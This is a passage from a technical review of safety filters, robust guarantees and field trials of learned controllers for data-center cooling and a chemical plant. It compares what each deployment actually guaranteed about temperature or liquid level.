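With γ = 1, the rule is the same as before. With γ = 0.5, the filter requires 0.25 at x = 2.9, slightly more than the 0.2 required by the earlier rule. At x = 2 it requires −0.2, where the earlier rule would have allowed −0.7. The filter starts to slow the warming well before the limit, so the equipment does not have to act abruptly at the limit.

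The designer has to find h, and there is no general method for doing so. Hsu and colleagues report that current methods work only for restricted classes of plants and scale poorly. If the plant is small enough for the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation and V is smooth, V can serve as h, which combines the largest safe set with the gentler intervention.

### The predictive safety filter

Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger avoid describing the safe set in advance. Their filter looks for a safe continuation from the current state, by solving an MPC problem at each step. The version for linear plants with bounded disturbances is in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018). It uses the tube from robust MPC, but minimizes the change to the policy's action instead of an operating cost. Before starting, the engineer needs a feedback correction,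 its tube, and a terminal set with a controller that is known to keep the plant safe from there. The filter then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the state and receive the policy's proposal.
2. Search for a nominal plan of N steps that respects the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set with room for the tube. Among all such plans, choose the one whose first action, including the feedback correction, is closest to the proposal.
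3. If the solver finds a plan, apply that first action and store the plan.
4. If it finds none, apply the next action from the last stored plan, corrected for the difference between the measured and the planned state.
5. If the solver keeps failing until the stored plan has run out, the plant has reached the terminal set. Apply the terminal set's own controller until step 2 succeeds again.

If there is no plan at the start but the plant is already in the terminal set, the filter begins with the terminal controller.

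In the toy room, with a three-step plan and the tube from the previous section, the nominal temperature must stay at or below 2.4 and the real temperature must stay within 0.6 of it. At x = 2.9 the policy again proposes −0.1. The allowed plan that comes closest to this proposal starts at z = 2.3 with v = −0.1, then holds z at 2.4 with v = 0. The error x − z is 0.6, so the correction adds 0.3 to v and the filter applies 0.2, as the simple rule did.

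Suppose the disturbance is then 0.2, so the room is still at 2.9, and the solver fails. The stored plan has the room at 2.4 with no extra cooling. The room is 0.5 above the plan, so the filter applies 0.25 of extra cooling, and the room can reach at most 2.95. A second failure would use the last stored action in the same way. After a third, the terminal controller would take over. This could be the ordinary feedback loop with its set point at 2.4.

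Step 4 is necessary even if every disturbance is within W, because the optimization problem can become infeasible one step after it had a solution. This can happen because Wabersich and Zeilinger place weaker requirements on the terminal set than is standard in tube MPC. They prove that the limits still hold at all times if the system starts in the terminal set or in any state where a plan exists. This is a Level III guarantee, provided that W contains every disturbance that occurs.

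*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) extends the method to nonlinear plants with a model fitted to data. If the filter finds no plan, it tries again with a plan one step shorter, which exists because the rest of the old plan qualifies. The margin widens along the plan, as in the design by Aswani and colleagues. The filter also keeps its backup plans in regions where the model is accurate enough, so it need not assume the worst error everywhere. The guarantee now holds over the whole run with a chosen probability. It requires a bound on the model error that is valid at that probability, and feedback that shrinks small deviations at a known rate. The tests were simulations of a pendulum and of a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

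### Training under a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make a policy worse, although many researchers have assumed that it does because it blocks exploration. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment. The policy may propose any action, and it learns from the results of the filtered actions.

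The filter keeps actions safe whatever the policy proposes, so no policy can do better under the filter than the best safe policy. A perfect filter also never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy achieves the same return with or without the filter. The optimal return under the filter therefore equals the best safe policy's return, and a policy within ε of the filtered optimum is within ε of the best safe policy when used with the same filter. An RL algorithm that converges in ordinary stationary problems also converges under the filter, and every training run stays safe.

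The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, one that is built on the largest safe set and intervenes only when an action would take the plant outside it. It also assumes that training starts inside that set and that the plant's behavior does not change over time. A filter with a smaller safe set keeps the plant just as safe but can reduce performance. If an engineer sets the disturbance bound in the toy room at 0.6 when the true bound is 0.3, the filter requires u ≥ x − 2.4, and the policy can never plan to run the room warmer than 2.4, although 2.7 would be safe.

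Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. The car has more than 40 measurements, too many for an exact Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, so they trained a fallback policy with RL and built two filters around it. One used a learned estimate of V. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. The second filter allowed no violations in any of five training runs per task. The first allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two standard unfiltered methods. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, and the policy learned faster on the circle task because the filter removed attempts that would have ended at the wall.

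The stopping test works because a stationary car is safe. A server room has no such safe stopped state, because the servers keep producing heat when the cooling stops. A filter for a cooling plant therefore needs a terminal set in which the equipment keeps working, which requires assumptions about that equipment.

The theorem also allows a policy to rely completely on the filter. In the toy room, if warmth saves money, a policy could learn to propose u = −1 at every step. The filter would change this to u = x − 2.7 near the limit and keep the room between 2.4 and 3.0, performing as well as any safe policy can. But if someone switched the filter off at x = 2.7, the room could be at 4.0 five minutes later. Oh and colleagues therefore tell users to deploy the policy with the same filter it was trained with.

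One remedy is to train the policy to account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe work that added the Hamilton-Jacobi value to the reward, which reduced how often the filter intervened and helped learning. For infrastructure, this seems worth a small loss of efficiency, because a policy that rarely needs correction leaves more time to notice a broken filter.

### Filters that are themselves learned

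A predictive safety filter needs a model of the system, which may be the hardest part to get. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the filter with reinforcement learning instead. They keep the form of a predictive filter's quadratic program but learn the numbers in its constraints. The reward penalizes safety violations and changes to the proposed action, and adds a bonus when the filter barely changes the action.

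This structure allows a check after training. For a linear plant, the check is an optimization problem that searches all states in a candidate safe set, and all possible proposals, for the worst next state. If that state is inside the set, the filter is safe forever. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so the paper proposes a relaxation that gives a lower bound. A failed check is inconclusive. The check needs the plant's equations, so only the training is model-free. It also assumes that the filter's solver runs until it converges, whereas during training the solver stops after a small fixed number of iterations, such as ten.

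The certificate does not account for disturbances. In the toy room, a filter that enforced u ≥ x − 3 would pass because the room never goes above 3 without a disturbance, but with w = 0.3 the room would reach 3.3.

In a simulation of a cart that balances a pole, with the largest errors added to the proposed actions, 85.31% of steps broke the limits without a filter and 9.56% did with an ordinary neural network as the filter. The learned quadratic program had no violations in 100 runs and needed about one thirty-sixth of the computation of a standard predictive filter. The standard filter is marked as failed in this test because its solver found no plan, which is harsh because Wabersich and Zeilinger designed steps 4 and 5 for such failures. The certificate does not apply to this test because the cart and pole are not a linear plant.

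*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses RL to learn its filter, with a reward of 1 for each step that stays in a set judged safe and a large penalty for leaving it. The resulting value gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. The bound is useful for comparing filters, but it applies to an average and does not rule out an early failure.

Another option is to certify the finished policy instead of using a filter, as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does. This saves computation during operation, but the policy must be certified again each time it is retrained.

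### What filters in buildings protect

Several studies have added safety filters to building controllers, mostly to enforce limits on something other than temperature. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri et al., 2026) simulates the heating of one bedroom in a Swiss research building. The grid operator could request, for example, 30% less energy use than usual during a stated period. A policy with only a penalty for excess use failed to meet some of these requests. The filter divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time and limits the heating valve to about that average, with a tolerance that shrinks toward the end of the period. With the filter, the controller met every request.

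This protection did not cover room temperature. Over a simulated month, deviations from the comfort range totalled 103.56 K h with the filter, 100.56 K h with the penalty alone and 97.12 K h with a simple on-off rule. The filter also raised energy use by 8% and cost by 7% compared with the penalty alone, though the on-off rule cost about twice as much as either.

A filter can guarantee a cap on energy without a model of the building, since closing the valve always reduces consumption. Jüni and colleagues describe the need for a model as a drawback of earlier work, which corrected unsafe states using an approximate building model. A worst-case guarantee on temperature can't avoid this need, because the filter has to predict how the room will respond.

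*STEMS* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system for coordinating several buildings, similarly separates safety limits from comfort. It uses control barrier functions to limit battery charge, each building's power and the total load on the grid, while indoor temperature is only a term in the reward. In simulations with real building data, the system cost 21% less to run than traditional control and had 65% fewer safety violations than other learning methods, but some violations remained. The power limits depend partly on loads that the controller cannot shift, so sometimes no permitted action exists. The system then stops charging the battery and reduces heating and cooling.

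*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Liebeskind et al., 2025) tested both kinds of controller in an occupied house, with a fixed rule that forbade thermostat set points below 17 °C. It reports energy savings of 18.1% for MPC and 20.9% for RL, with overlapping confidence intervals. It also credits the rule with ensuring that the house never became dangerously cold, whatever the policy did. But the rule guarantees only the set point. If the heating had broken down in winter, the set point would have stayed at 17 °C or higher while the house got colder.

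### Overcaution, dead ends and the time between samples

Safe sets are often too small to be practical. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves is safe from collisions but unacceptable to customers. The predictive filter can partly solve this problem by enlarging a safe set that the engineer already has. Suppose an operator can prove only that the toy room is safe at 25 °C and below, or x ≤ 1. With a four-step plan, the filter still lets the policy use the whole range up to 27 °C. After any permitted first action, the plan can lower the nominal x from 2.4 to 0.3 in the remaining three steps, which brings the real x below 1. The filter requires a larger calculation at every step, but a plant that acts every five minutes has ample time for it.

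Shrinking W as the filter observes milder disturbances also reduces caution, but it is riskier because a mild period does not rule out a large disturbance later. Hsu and colleagues note that filters that adjust to observed behavior in this way usually cannot guarantee safety for all time without further assumptions.

A filter can also reach a state in which it permits no action. This never happens if W is correct and the construction is complete, so if it does, the operator knows that an assumption has failed. The filter must still send the equipment a command, and the stored plan may not provide the best one. When the toy room is at 3.2, no tube plan exists and the stored plan gives u = 0.4. If the disturbance stays at 0.5 and the terminal controller uses the same correction, the room settles at 3.4, whereas full cooling would bring it down to 2.7 in one step. A designer can program the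 filter to apply maximum cooling whenever the room is outside the tube, or to hand over to a separate backup controller.

The last difficulty is that the toy room's equation leaves out what happens between measurements. At x = 2.9 with u = 0.2, a burst of computing could add 0.6 °C in the first half of the step, and a lull could remove 0.3 °C in the second half. The total is w = 0.3, which is within W, and the next reading is 3.0, but the room was at 3.4 halfway through the step. The toy room's equation covers only the moments of measurement, whereas the proof for barrier functions assumes continuous control, which a computer acting at intervals can't provide. Hsu and colleagues say that practical versions therefore demand a little more than the inequality requires. In a cooling plant, an engineer can work out how far the temperature could rise above the filter's limit within a step and lower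 the limit by that much. If 0.6 °C is the largest such burst, the worst case starts at x = 3 with u = 0.3. The room then reaches 3 − 0.15 + 0.6 = 3.45 halfway through the step, so the filter's limit would have to be 2.55 instead of 3. Measuring and acting more often would reduce this margin, if the equipment can respond that quickly.

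## Trials in data centers and a chemical plant

Companies that have put learned controllers on live equipment have mostly relied on simpler safeguards than robust MPC or a formal safety filter. These simpler safeguards include narrow operating ranges, checks on each command, keeping the old controller on standby, and operators who can step in. Some limit the controller's commands, which is fairly easy, while others try to limit the resulting temperatures.

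### Google's checks on each command

In 2016, Google began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings for its data centers, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao report that by August 2018 a new system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

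Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software discards actions with low confidence estimates and those that violate the operators' list of constraints. It sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data center, where the local control system checks it against a second list of constraints before carrying it out.

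The confidence estimates and the double check are two of the system's eight safeguards. Software also monitors the plant continuously for violations, and the cloud and the data center communicate constantly. The other four safeguards cover the return to ordinary control. If the AI violates a constraint, the plant switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Hand-written rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

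The double check works best for limits on the commands themselves. A local control system can reliably refuse a water temperature setting above a fixed maximum, because it can read the setting. Checking how hot the servers will be in half an hour requires a prediction, and if both checks relied on the same prediction, both would fail when it was wrong. Gamble and Gao do not say what kinds of limits the two lists contain. The switch to a neutral state needs no prediction, but it happens only after a violation. It can still protect the servers if the operators set the constraint well below the temperature that would damage them.

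Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This is an informal version of the margin in robust MPC. In the toy room, limiting the AI's target to at most x = 2 leaves a one-degree margin, enough for any single disturbance of up to 1. That may well be safer than a tube calculated from a disturbance set that is too small, but without a disturbance set, the operator can't calculate how much of the margin the plant needs.

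At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and nine months later it used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Because the baseline is historical, changes in the plant or its load may account for some of the savings. The percentages also apply only to cooling, which takes 7% of the electricity at efficient hyperscale sites, according to the IEA. At such a site, a 30% saving on cooling is about 2% of total electricity use.

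Some of the savings came from actions that surprised the operators. In winter, for instance, the AI learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the total energy used for cooling. A narrow operating range limits the damage when such an action is a mistake.

### A model from three hours of random settings

Lazic and colleagues worked on a different part of Google's cooling, a server floor with many dozens of air handlers. During their three hours of random settings, each fan speed and valve opening followed this rule:

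u[k+1] = u[k] + v[k], kept between u_min and u_max

Here v is a random change no larger than the equipment should make in 30 seconds. For a new floor with no records to set the limits from, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. The limits apply to each control separately, so in principle every fan could reach its minimum at the same time, which may never have happened in past operation. This is very unlikely in three hours with dozens of fans moving independently.

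Lazic and colleagues compared this model, trained on random data, with one trained on the week of PID logs and another trained on three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best according to its current model. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. An index of fan power and water use, where lower is better, averaged 110.2 with the random data, 117.9 with the logs and 140.4 with the third model. The water entering the air handlers was somewhat warmer during the third test, but the third model still had the highest index when they compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads. A likely reason is that a controller that avoids actions its model rates badly collects no data on them, so it cannot correct the model where those ratings are wrong.

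The advantage over the logs is less certain. The figures cover only readings close to the temperature and pressure targets, which made up 86%, 77% and 88% of the data for the three models. Over all readings, the first two models had almost the same cost, 115.9 and 116.6. However, Lazic and colleagues warn that these averages are not directly comparable, because temperatures, pressures and disturbances differed.

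They also compared a day of MPC with a week of PID control. For this test, both controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above the entering water. The table shows the cost index.

| Entering water | Server load, share of maximum | PID | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
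| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) credit this work with a 17.9% cost reduction, which matches the last row. But the index is based on squared control settings and only approximates the real cost. This controller reduced the real cost by 6%, and a version that regulated the cold aisle directly reduced it by 9.3%. Lazic and colleagues claim a potential saving of about 9% of the floor's cooling cost and say that a precise figure would require longer experiments.

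The planner leaves no margin for model error. It treats its predictions as exact and relies on replanning every 30 seconds to correct errors. Lazic and colleagues estimated the typical size of the prediction errors, but they used this estimate to decide which new readings should update the model, not to keep the temperature further from a limit. The planner's objective also penalizes a reading one degree above the set point as much as one that is one degree below.

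The only protection against overheating is therefore the margin between the set point and the temperature that would harm the servers, and people choose that margin by judgment. Lazic and colleagues see it as a benefit that their controller can run at less conservative set points. That is reasonable if its errors are smaller, but a test of a few days cannot bound the largest error. The controller also regulates the median of each local group of sensors, which protects it against a broken sensor but can hide a single hot rack.

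### Temperature as a term in the reward

Zhan and colleagues tested offline RL in two server rooms of a large commercial data center in China, which host a video-sharing website. Their policy learned from about 180,000 recorded time steps in one room and 140,000 in the other, taken five minutes apart. Its reward is

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρ))

where f is a unit's fan speed, o its valve opening, and L the temperature of the air leaving it, which should stay below a threshold ρ. T is the reading of a cold-aisle sensor in °C, and 25 °C is the limit. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the four weights β give the terms a similar average size.

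The temperature penalty rises smoothly through the limit. Before weighting, it is 0.31 for a sensor at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. Because the reward adds up the penalties from all sensors, a room that breaks the limit can receive a smaller total penalty than one that stays within it. Ten sensors at 24 °C give a total of 3.13, while nine at 22 °C and one at 26 °C give only 1.75, although the extra cooling for those nine sensors would use more energy.

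To make the policy reliable, Zhan and colleagues kept it close to the recorded actions and also built physical knowledge into the model from which it learns. The model's structure reflects which cooling units affect which sensors, and training pushes its forward and backward predictions to agree, as the laws of physics would require. This made the model's predictions more accurate but does not limit how large its errors can be. Before letting a policy control the equipment, they tested it on recorded data and inspected the actions it proposed.

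The system averaged each of the policy's commands with the previous four and sent the result directly to the cooling units. Averaging prevents abrupt changes but slows the response to an emergency. In the toy room, if the policy's command jumped to u = 1 after a period at 0, the equipment would apply 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 before reaching full cooling 20 minutes later. By then, the room would be 2 °C warmer than with an immediate response. Zhan and colleagues describe no safety filter that would override the average in such a case.

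The data center's operator gave the policy control in stages. At first the policy controlled 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest. Later it controlled 6 units, and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by the cooling units as a share of the energy used by the servers. With all units under the policy, this share fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% in one room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the other. Across all stages, the improvement was 14 to 21%.

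That percentage covers the fans and other equipment in the room, but not the chillers that supply the cold water. A controller could save fan energy by using more cold water, which would make the chillers use more energy. This policy did open the valves slightly more, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the entering water. Their PID baseline comes from two days in May, while the runs with all units come from late October and November. However, the share also dropped between the hours just before the policy took over and the hours just after, so the difference in season does not explain the whole saving.

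Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of experiments between January and December 2024. These included a 14-day test in which the policy controlled four units. PID controllers then ran the same units for another 14 days and also kept temperatures below 25 °C. For much of the time, PID controllers ran other units in the same room as the policy and could compensate for a poor decision. In the main comparison, the policy controlled every unit for only 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other.

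Because no operator would accept overheating in a working data center, Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods on a testbed of 22 servers and one air conditioner. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their policy had no violations. CCA, an RL method designed for data-center cooling, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, performed poorly on thermal safety. CQL uses conservative estimates of future reward, which does not necessarily prevent overheating.

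Zhan and colleagues also trained versions of their own policy with 5 and 10 times the usual temperature penalty. None of these versions broke the limit, and energy use barely changed. They conclude that the reward needs little tuning. Another possible explanation is that six-hour tests at a steady load rarely reached conditions where the size of the penalty matters.

### Training and checking in simulation

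In Meta's pilot region, the simulator-trained policy reduced supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged over a couple of years and a range of weather. If fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less air. Meta reports that temperatures "never went out of spec", and by 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centers.

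The policy supplies only the airflow set point to the building's management system, which has separate control loops for temperature, humidity and airflow. This reduces the harm a bad decision can do, although too little air can still overheat a hall. Meta argues that training in simulation also makes the policy more reliable in unusual conditions, but the simulations can include only conditions that someone anticipated. Meta's account gives no bound on the simulator's error and describes no check on the set points before they reach the fans.

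*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a digital twin that would check each proposed action by simulating it. A human expert could also review the action before the equipment carried it out. The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, have so far tested this only in simulation. Their best policy used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

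The twin was calibrated with records from a real data center, and its average errors ranged from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning water to 2.9% for pump power. These are averages, so the error could be larger in an unusual hour. The test also used the twin in place of the real plant, so it could not show what happens when the two differ. The paper acknowledges that the approach lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation and describes RL in production-scale data centers as still at an early stage.

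### Two valves in a chemical plant

The clearest public description of safeguards around a learned controller comes from an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional automation had not managed both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control company Yokogawa.

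Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed an RL algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). The project introduced it in three steps, which Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes:

1. The algorithm learned on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers reviewed its behavior, and operators entered its valve settings by hand when they agreed with them. This lasted six months.
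3. The algorithm controlled the valves directly.

The first period of direct control lasted 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators never had to take over, and all of the column's product met specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after about another year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years. It uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. PID loops had not been able to run these valves, so there is no figure for the saving over conventional automation.

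Fixed rules limit what the algorithm may do. The plant's existing alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which automatically block an action or stop equipment when a reading passes a limit. Operators can also switch the algorithm off and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Control Global reports.

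Operators had the option to switch the AI off, and during the first 35 days they phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later came to trust it. How well a human override works depends on how well operators can judge whether a strange valve movement is clever or dangerous.

The algorithm keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and the plant's staff would like to reach 2%. The 5% figure describes normal performance, and neither company states a range of disturbances for which it is certain to hold. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, says reward design is the key to reinforcement learning, which suggests that the level is a training goal rather than a proven limit. If the level became dangerous, the interlocks and the operators would have to protect the plant.

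It is unclear how well the algorithm works after changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says that the same AI model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but in the later case study it says that a new version began running in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the case study weakens the claim that the model needed no change.

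### Deployments in 2026

New deployments continue even though many operators have become more skeptical. In industry surveys that *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* cites, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

Equinix, which runs data centers for other companies, uses a learned model at several sites to make small changes to the temperature and humidity of the cooling air. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) reports that the model saves 900 megawatt-hours a year at a site in Frankfurt. At a site in Singapore, it improved power usage effectiveness (PUE) by 10% a year. PUE is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so it cannot fall below 1. A drop from 1.5 to 1.35, for example, is a 10% improvement in PUE but removes 30% of the overhead, which is the energy that doesn't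 reach the computers.

An "AI gateway" checks every recommendation and rejects any that would take the data center outside its safe operating range. The model learns from these rejections. The gateway resembles a safety filter, but its protection depends on what it checks. At x = 2.9 in the toy room, a gateway that only checked whether u was between −1 and 1 would accept u = −0.1, which the safety filter had to change. Benitez does not explain how the gateway determines that a recommendation is unsafe, so there is not enough evidence for the claim that it rules out unexpected consequences for customers.

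Heat loads change faster in liquid-cooled AI facilities, where thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds when a large training job starts. A PID loop reacts only once the coolant has warmed up, three to five minutes later. The company Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 account, describes an RL agent that responds to the server racks' electricity use instead. In under 10 seconds, it adjusts the set points of the units that pump coolant to the racks. In tests on working clusters, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, coolant temperature overshot its target by 75 to 80% less than under well-tuned PID. CoreWeave and Phaidra are now extending the system to CoreWeave's other liquid-cooled equipment.

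Reading the power early reduces the disturbance that the controller has to allow for. In the toy room, if power readings revealed 0.2 of a disturbance of 0.3 before the controller chose u, only 0.1 would remain unknown, and a robust controller could use a smaller margin. Phaidra similarly concludes that operators can safely run the water warmer. But it reports only how much the overshoots shrank, and a worst-case margin depends on the largest overshoot that could still occur. Its announcement also does not describe what happens if the power readings or the agent fail. The processors have some protection of their own because they slow down when they get too hot.

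The Japanese telecom company KDDI has used AI to control air conditioning since fiscal 2024 and has cut the power it uses for cooling by about 35%, according to GSMA's *KDDI*. The system runs only the minimum equipment needed, whereas Google's operators learned from their AI to spread the load over more units. Idle units can act as spares, but only if they start quickly enough when another unit fails.

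In the other project, Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two companies planned to start testing an AI cooling system in July 2026 and hope to sell it. Refindustry's *NTT Data and Daikin Test AI-Based Data Center Cooling Control* explains that the AI estimates conditions inside the servers from their power use and from temperature data, without direct access to detailed internal readings. Any guarantee for such a system would have to account for the error in that estimate.

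### What each trial guaranteed

The table uses the safety levels from Brunke and colleagues, which range from Level I, where the controller is only encouraged to respect a limit, to Level III, where it is guaranteed to respect the limit even in the worst case.

| Trial | Method | Reported result | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling systems, 2018 | Neural-network predictions of each action's effects | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | Two checks on each command; none stated for temperature |
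| Google server floor, 2018 | MPC with a learned linear model | 6 to 9% lower cooling cost on the floor | Level III for fan speeds and valves; Level I for temperature |
| Two server rooms in China, 2024 | Offline RL | 14 to 21% better efficiency of the cooling units; no violations observed | Level I for temperature |
| Meta, since 2021 | RL trained in a simulator | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | At most Level I for temperature |
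| ENEOS Materials, since 2022 | RL trained in a simulator | About 40% less steam than manual control | Fixed rules limit the AI, with separate alarms and interlocks; none stated for liquid level |
| Equinix, reported 2026 | RL | 900 MWh a year saved in Frankfurt | Gateway rejects unsafe recommendations; none stated for temperature |
| CoreWeave, 2026 | RL with early power readings | 75 to 80% less overshoot than PID | None stated |

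Neither these deployments nor the chiller trials that Luo and colleagues ran with the equipment maker Trane have a published worst-case guarantee for the temperature or liquid level that matters most. A company could have an unpublished analysis, but such a guarantee starts from a stated disturbance set, and none of the public accounts includes one. The closest precedent is the research by Aswani and colleagues at Berkeley. Their method has a worst-case proof and ran on real heating and cooling equipment, but those runs did not test the guarantee.

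A formal margin would use some extra energy, but some plants could add one and still use much less than they do now. Jadhav and Liu simulated the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and found that its existing controls pump 2.9 times the minimum flow of water needed to keep the equipment within its thermal limit. Pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so cutting the flow to 1.5 times the minimum would reduce the pumps' electricity use by about 86% and still leave a 50% margin.

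## When constraints, sensors and equipment differ from the model

DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tried a learned controller on two chiller plants, and Luo and colleagues reported the problems. The constraints were incomplete or contradictory, the models missed the effects of the controls, and the sensors and equipment changed over time. The controller had no worst-case guarantee, but each of these problems would have violated an assumption that such a guarantee depends on.

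### The trials and the algorithm

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This comparison is fairer than one against the previous year's records, and the team had also tuned the old rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

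Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, probably because the controller has few choices when equipment is running near full capacity. Mistakes are also hardest to correct under these conditions.

The controller repeated these steps every five minutes:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of the 12 settings, all of which obey the written limits on actions.
2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement will reach.
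3. Discard the combination if μ + α·σ is above the limit for any measurement. Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is 1.
4. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of steps, choose at random instead, favoring combinations that look cheap but uncertain.

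Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5 °F passes, because the two add up to 44.7 °F. A combination with a lower average of 44.0 °F fails if its standard deviation is 1.2 °F, because the sum is then 45.2 °F.

Step 3 is a sensible precaution, but the spread of an ensemble does not bound its error. Even if the errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed would break its limit about 16% of the time. Searching for the best-scoring of 100,000 candidates also tends to select actions whose temperatures the networks have underestimated.

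Luo and colleagues thought they could not guarantee that future measurements would stay within hard limits, citing random influences such as the weather. Randomness alone does not rule out a guarantee, because an engineer can include the hottest plausible day in the disturbance set. But the team had no bound on the error of their networks. The plant managers tolerated small violations, and the learned controller stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules did.

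### Constraints that were hard to write down

The managers could look at a situation and say whether anything was wrong, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. After many discussions, the team had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. Some were complicated, such as a temperature limit that used three nested minimum and maximum operations on six other quantities, including measurements and values that the managers might change.

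Rules that are each reasonable can together leave the controller with no permitted action. In the toy room, the temperature limit requires u ≥ x − 2.7. Suppose a manager adds a rule that the cooling may change by at most 0.3 per step, to protect the equipment. At x = 2.3, the controller chooses u = −0.4, which the temperature limit allows. A disturbance of 0.2 then takes the room to x = 2.9, where the temperature limit requires u ≥ 0.2 but the new rule requires u ≤ −0.1.

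At some steps in the trials, no combination passed the checks, so control reverted to the old rules while the team looked for the conflict and worked with Trane to resolve it. The team also found limits that were too tight by looking for actions taken under the old rules that the learned controller was not allowed to take.

Enlarging the disturbance set makes such conflicts worse, because it requires more cooling and leaves fewer permitted actions. But an engineer can find the conflicts before the controller runs by computing a robust invariant set for all the written rules together. In the example, this calculation would rule out u = −0.4 at x = 2.3.

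*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) explains that building controllers more often avoid the problem by softening the limits. It describes an earlier controller on a real campus that aimed for an average violation rate of 5% and used 20.5% less energy than the default controller. An average target may be acceptable for offices, but it cannot replace a hard limit on server temperature.

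A missing constraint is more dangerous than a conflicting one because the controller keeps running. It may do something the old rules never did, and this can look just like a new way to save energy. For example, the learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, which saved energy overall. Only someone who understands the plant can tell such a discovery from the effect of a missing constraint. Experts have a chance to do so if they review recommendations before anyone applies them, as they did for six months at the ENEOS plant.

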